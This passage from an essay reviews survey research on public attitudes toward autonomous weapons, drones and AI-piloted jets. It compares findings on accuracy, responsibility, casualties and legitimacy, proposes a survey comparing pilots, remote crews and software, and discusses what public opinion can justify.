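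Support for letting the software decide rose from a tiny minority to a majority when the software was modestly more accurate. A much larger advantage had little further effect, and the small rise in the last row could be due to chance. Carter was right that people want a human to decide if everything else is equal, but most gave up that preference to protect civilians. About a third insisted on a human even when the software was much safer.

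People initially disliked the autonomous drone partly because they assumed it was less accurate. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 other Americans to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong target, the average answer was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone. One participant in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

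The arguments philosophers focus on had less influence. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, most thought it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they chose. Telling participants that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference either. In the same survey, 41% thought it less ethical for software to kill someone than for a human operator to do so, but 71% saw no difference in dignity, so at least some of those who objected must have had other reasons.

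The experiment presented the error rates as established facts from earlier operations, which is an important limitation because nobody has such figures for autonomous jets. Voters might not believe an air force that claimed to have them. Rosendorf and colleagues also cite evidence that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, so a video of an autonomous jet killing a family could reduce public support by more than a favourable statistic could restore.

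### Beyond the United States

People may also have been unusually willing to accept an autonomous attack because the experiment involved insurgents. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a related experiment, reported in *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of enemy made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, though support was higher in China.

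The largest recent survey found less resistance than Ipsos did. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country the least popular was an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average score was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put even Britain above it.)

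This is hard to reconcile with 61% opposition. The two surveys were about seven years apart, and the war in Ukraine may have changed opinions in between. The questions also differed, and people may find a "defence system" easier to accept than a weapon that hunts for targets. An average can also hide deep divisions. If half a country answered 1 and the other half answered 7, the average would be 4 even though half the country was strongly opposed.

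Jungherr and colleagues also looked at who supported military AI. Each extra point of belief that AI benefits society was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each extra point of willingness to use military force with 0.17 points more. People who thought it was always wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but hardly differed from others on the six uses as a whole. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries. A person's opinion of AI in general therefore predicts their view of military AI far better than their nationality does, and public acceptance of AI pilots may depend partly on people's experience with AI at work and at home.

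### Trust and blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, used three experiments with a representative sample of Americans to test how a system's autonomy affects support, trust and blame. They found that autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was. This seems to conflict with the estimates of 55% and 37% in Rosendorf's earlier survey. One possible explanation is that Rosendorf's participants judged the two drones side by side, which draws attention to the difference between them.

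Autonomy did reduce *interpersonal trust*, roughly the kind of trust we place in a person rather than a tool. People also blamed the drone operator less for civilian deaths when the drone was more autonomous. This result suggests that the public may be more forgiving than Devitt feared. She expected society to punish operators for failures they couldn't prevent. An air force might still blame the operator, since investigators and commanders have reasons to protect the programme that the public doesn't.

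### What matters more than a pilot

People may care more about how many civilians a strike kills, or who authorised it, than about where the pilot is. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) presented 1,046 Americans with pairs of hypothetical strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. They randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths to estimate the effect of each.

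Participants approved of 31.5% of strikes that would kill "some" people and 16.3% of those that would kill "a massive amount". The chance of destroying the factory mattered less. They approved of 26.5% of strikes with a 95% chance and 19.8% of those with a 65% chance.

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties matter most to approval of a strike, followed by the type of weapon, but their estimates are less clear-cut. On a five-point scale, approval fell by 0.57 points when deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount". Using nuclear instead of conventional weapons lowered approval by 0.91 points, even with the same number of deaths, while using cluster bombs lowered it by only 0.24.

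None of the strikes involved a drone, and their descriptions didn't mention a pilot, so we have to guess how people would judge an autonomous jet. If they regard it as just another bomber, the number of deaths should matter more to them than who or what is flying. But if campaigners give it the same stigma as poison gas, people may reject it however few civilians it kills. The large shift in Rosendorf's experiment suggests that it doesn't have that stigma yet.

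Approval from allies may also make drone strikes more acceptable to the public. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, Lushenko asked 555 Americans in 2021 to rate the moral legitimacy of a strike in which a fictional Country A killed a terrorist and one civilian in Country B. The average rating was 6.2 out of 10. Ratings were nearly a point higher when Country A used drones only as a battlefield tactic and let its allies approve the strikes than when it consulted nobody. But participants who read about tactical use also read that Country A had few drones and preferred raids, so it isn't clear which of these details raised their ratings.

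Participants also combined several moral ideas, including soldiers' courage, soldiers' safety and the protection of civilians. This is evidence against the view that the public finds drone strikes illegitimate only because nobody shows courage in carrying them out. But every strike in the study used a drone, so the study didn't test whether having a pilot aboard would raise the ratings.

Lushenko measured whether Americans believed a strike was legitimate, and did not ask the people of Country B. That belief is closer to public support than to legitimacy itself.

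### The people under the aircraft

Real surveys also largely leave out people who live where drones are used in war. Ipsos didn't poll anyone in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia, where the United States had authorised nearly 1,000 drone strikes by September 2016, according to figures that Schneider and Macdonald cite. Jungherr and colleagues left out countries with active fighting, including Ukraine. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) observe in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* that research on drone strikes has concentrated on Americans, and they ran their own experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. These experiments are useful additions, but people in those countries have had a very different experience of drones from villagers in Yemen.

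Lushenko does mention one study of people who have lived under American drones, for which Neha Ansari interviewed 116 residents of Pakistan. She found that they regarded the strikes as more legitimate after President Obama adopted stricter rules to protect civilians. One called the drone "a justice-delivering technology". So few interviews can't show how common that opinion is, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone under a drone sees it as an insult.

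### A survey that would compare all three

None of these studies asked people to judge the same strike by a pilot aboard, a remote crew and an AI. A better survey could use the example of the radar beside the road. Some participants would read that a pilot above the target decides to bomb, some that a remote crew decides, and the rest that software decides within limits set by a commander. The researchers would also vary the risk to civilians and whether the enemy could shoot the jet down. They would first explain each arrangement and check that participants understood it, because many Americans think the F-16 is a drone.

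Each participant would then say whether she approved of the strike and whether the attacker could justify it to people who live beside the road. The researchers would need about 385 people in each group, or about 1,150 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 40%. They would need roughly four times as many to find out whether having a pilot affects approval more when civilians are in danger, because they would have to compare differences between groups.

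If approval were the same for the pilot and the remote crew but lower for the AI, Carter would be right about the decision, and it would not matter whether the person was in the cockpit. If approval were higher for the pilot than for the other two, advocates of a human aboard would have the public support that they have so far been unable to show. The researchers could then tell all the respondents that the bomb had killed a family and ask again, to see whether support fell further for the AI than for the pilot or the remote crew.

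Researchers should run the same survey in places that foreign aircraft have bombed, with the road set in the participants' own district. Otherwise we would know only what citizens of the attacking country think about the danger to other people. The survey would be difficult to run, since participants may be afraid of whoever controls the area, and some will have lost relatives.

### What popularity can show

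Campaigners cite the Martens Clause, a provision in the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, to argue that public opinion has a legal role. Under the clause, "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in war even where no specific rule applies. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, think this gives the public a say about new weapons, though they criticise the design of many surveys.

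But public conscience can't just mean majority opinion in a poll. Allison and colleagues cite a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in which most Americans would have backed a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. That majority is no reason to think the attack would be right. The people who approved of it were weighing their own country's soldiers against strangers who had no say.

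Popular opinion is better evidence about right and wrong when people are well informed and have nothing to gain from their answer. Surveys of Americans about American drones often meet neither condition. Many participants don't know what a Predator drone is, and American pilots are safer if the public approves of drones.

Citizens are still entitled to decide what their government does in their name and with their money. They may refuse to buy autonomous jets because they find them repugnant, even if philosophers can't explain what is wrong with using them. Public opposition can therefore be a good reason not to use a weapon that would otherwise be morally acceptable. But public approval can't make an unacceptable weapon acceptable, because voters have no right to accept a risk on behalf of civilians in another country.

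Public approval can show whether a government will be able to keep a policy going, and for how long. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that a ban on autonomous weapons may become hard to sustain if software becomes better than people at recognising civilians. They recommend that campaigners combine moral arguments with arguments about mistakes, because better technology could make the latter obsolete.

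The views of people who might be bombed should count for more. Those views can't make an unjust war just, but they matter a great deal when someone objects to a weapon on those people's behalf. Sparrow's argument that robots treat their victims "like vermin" depends partly on how people feel about being attacked by one. If villagers beside the radar said they would rather face accurate software than a frightened pilot, it would be hard to argue that respect for them requires a pilot.
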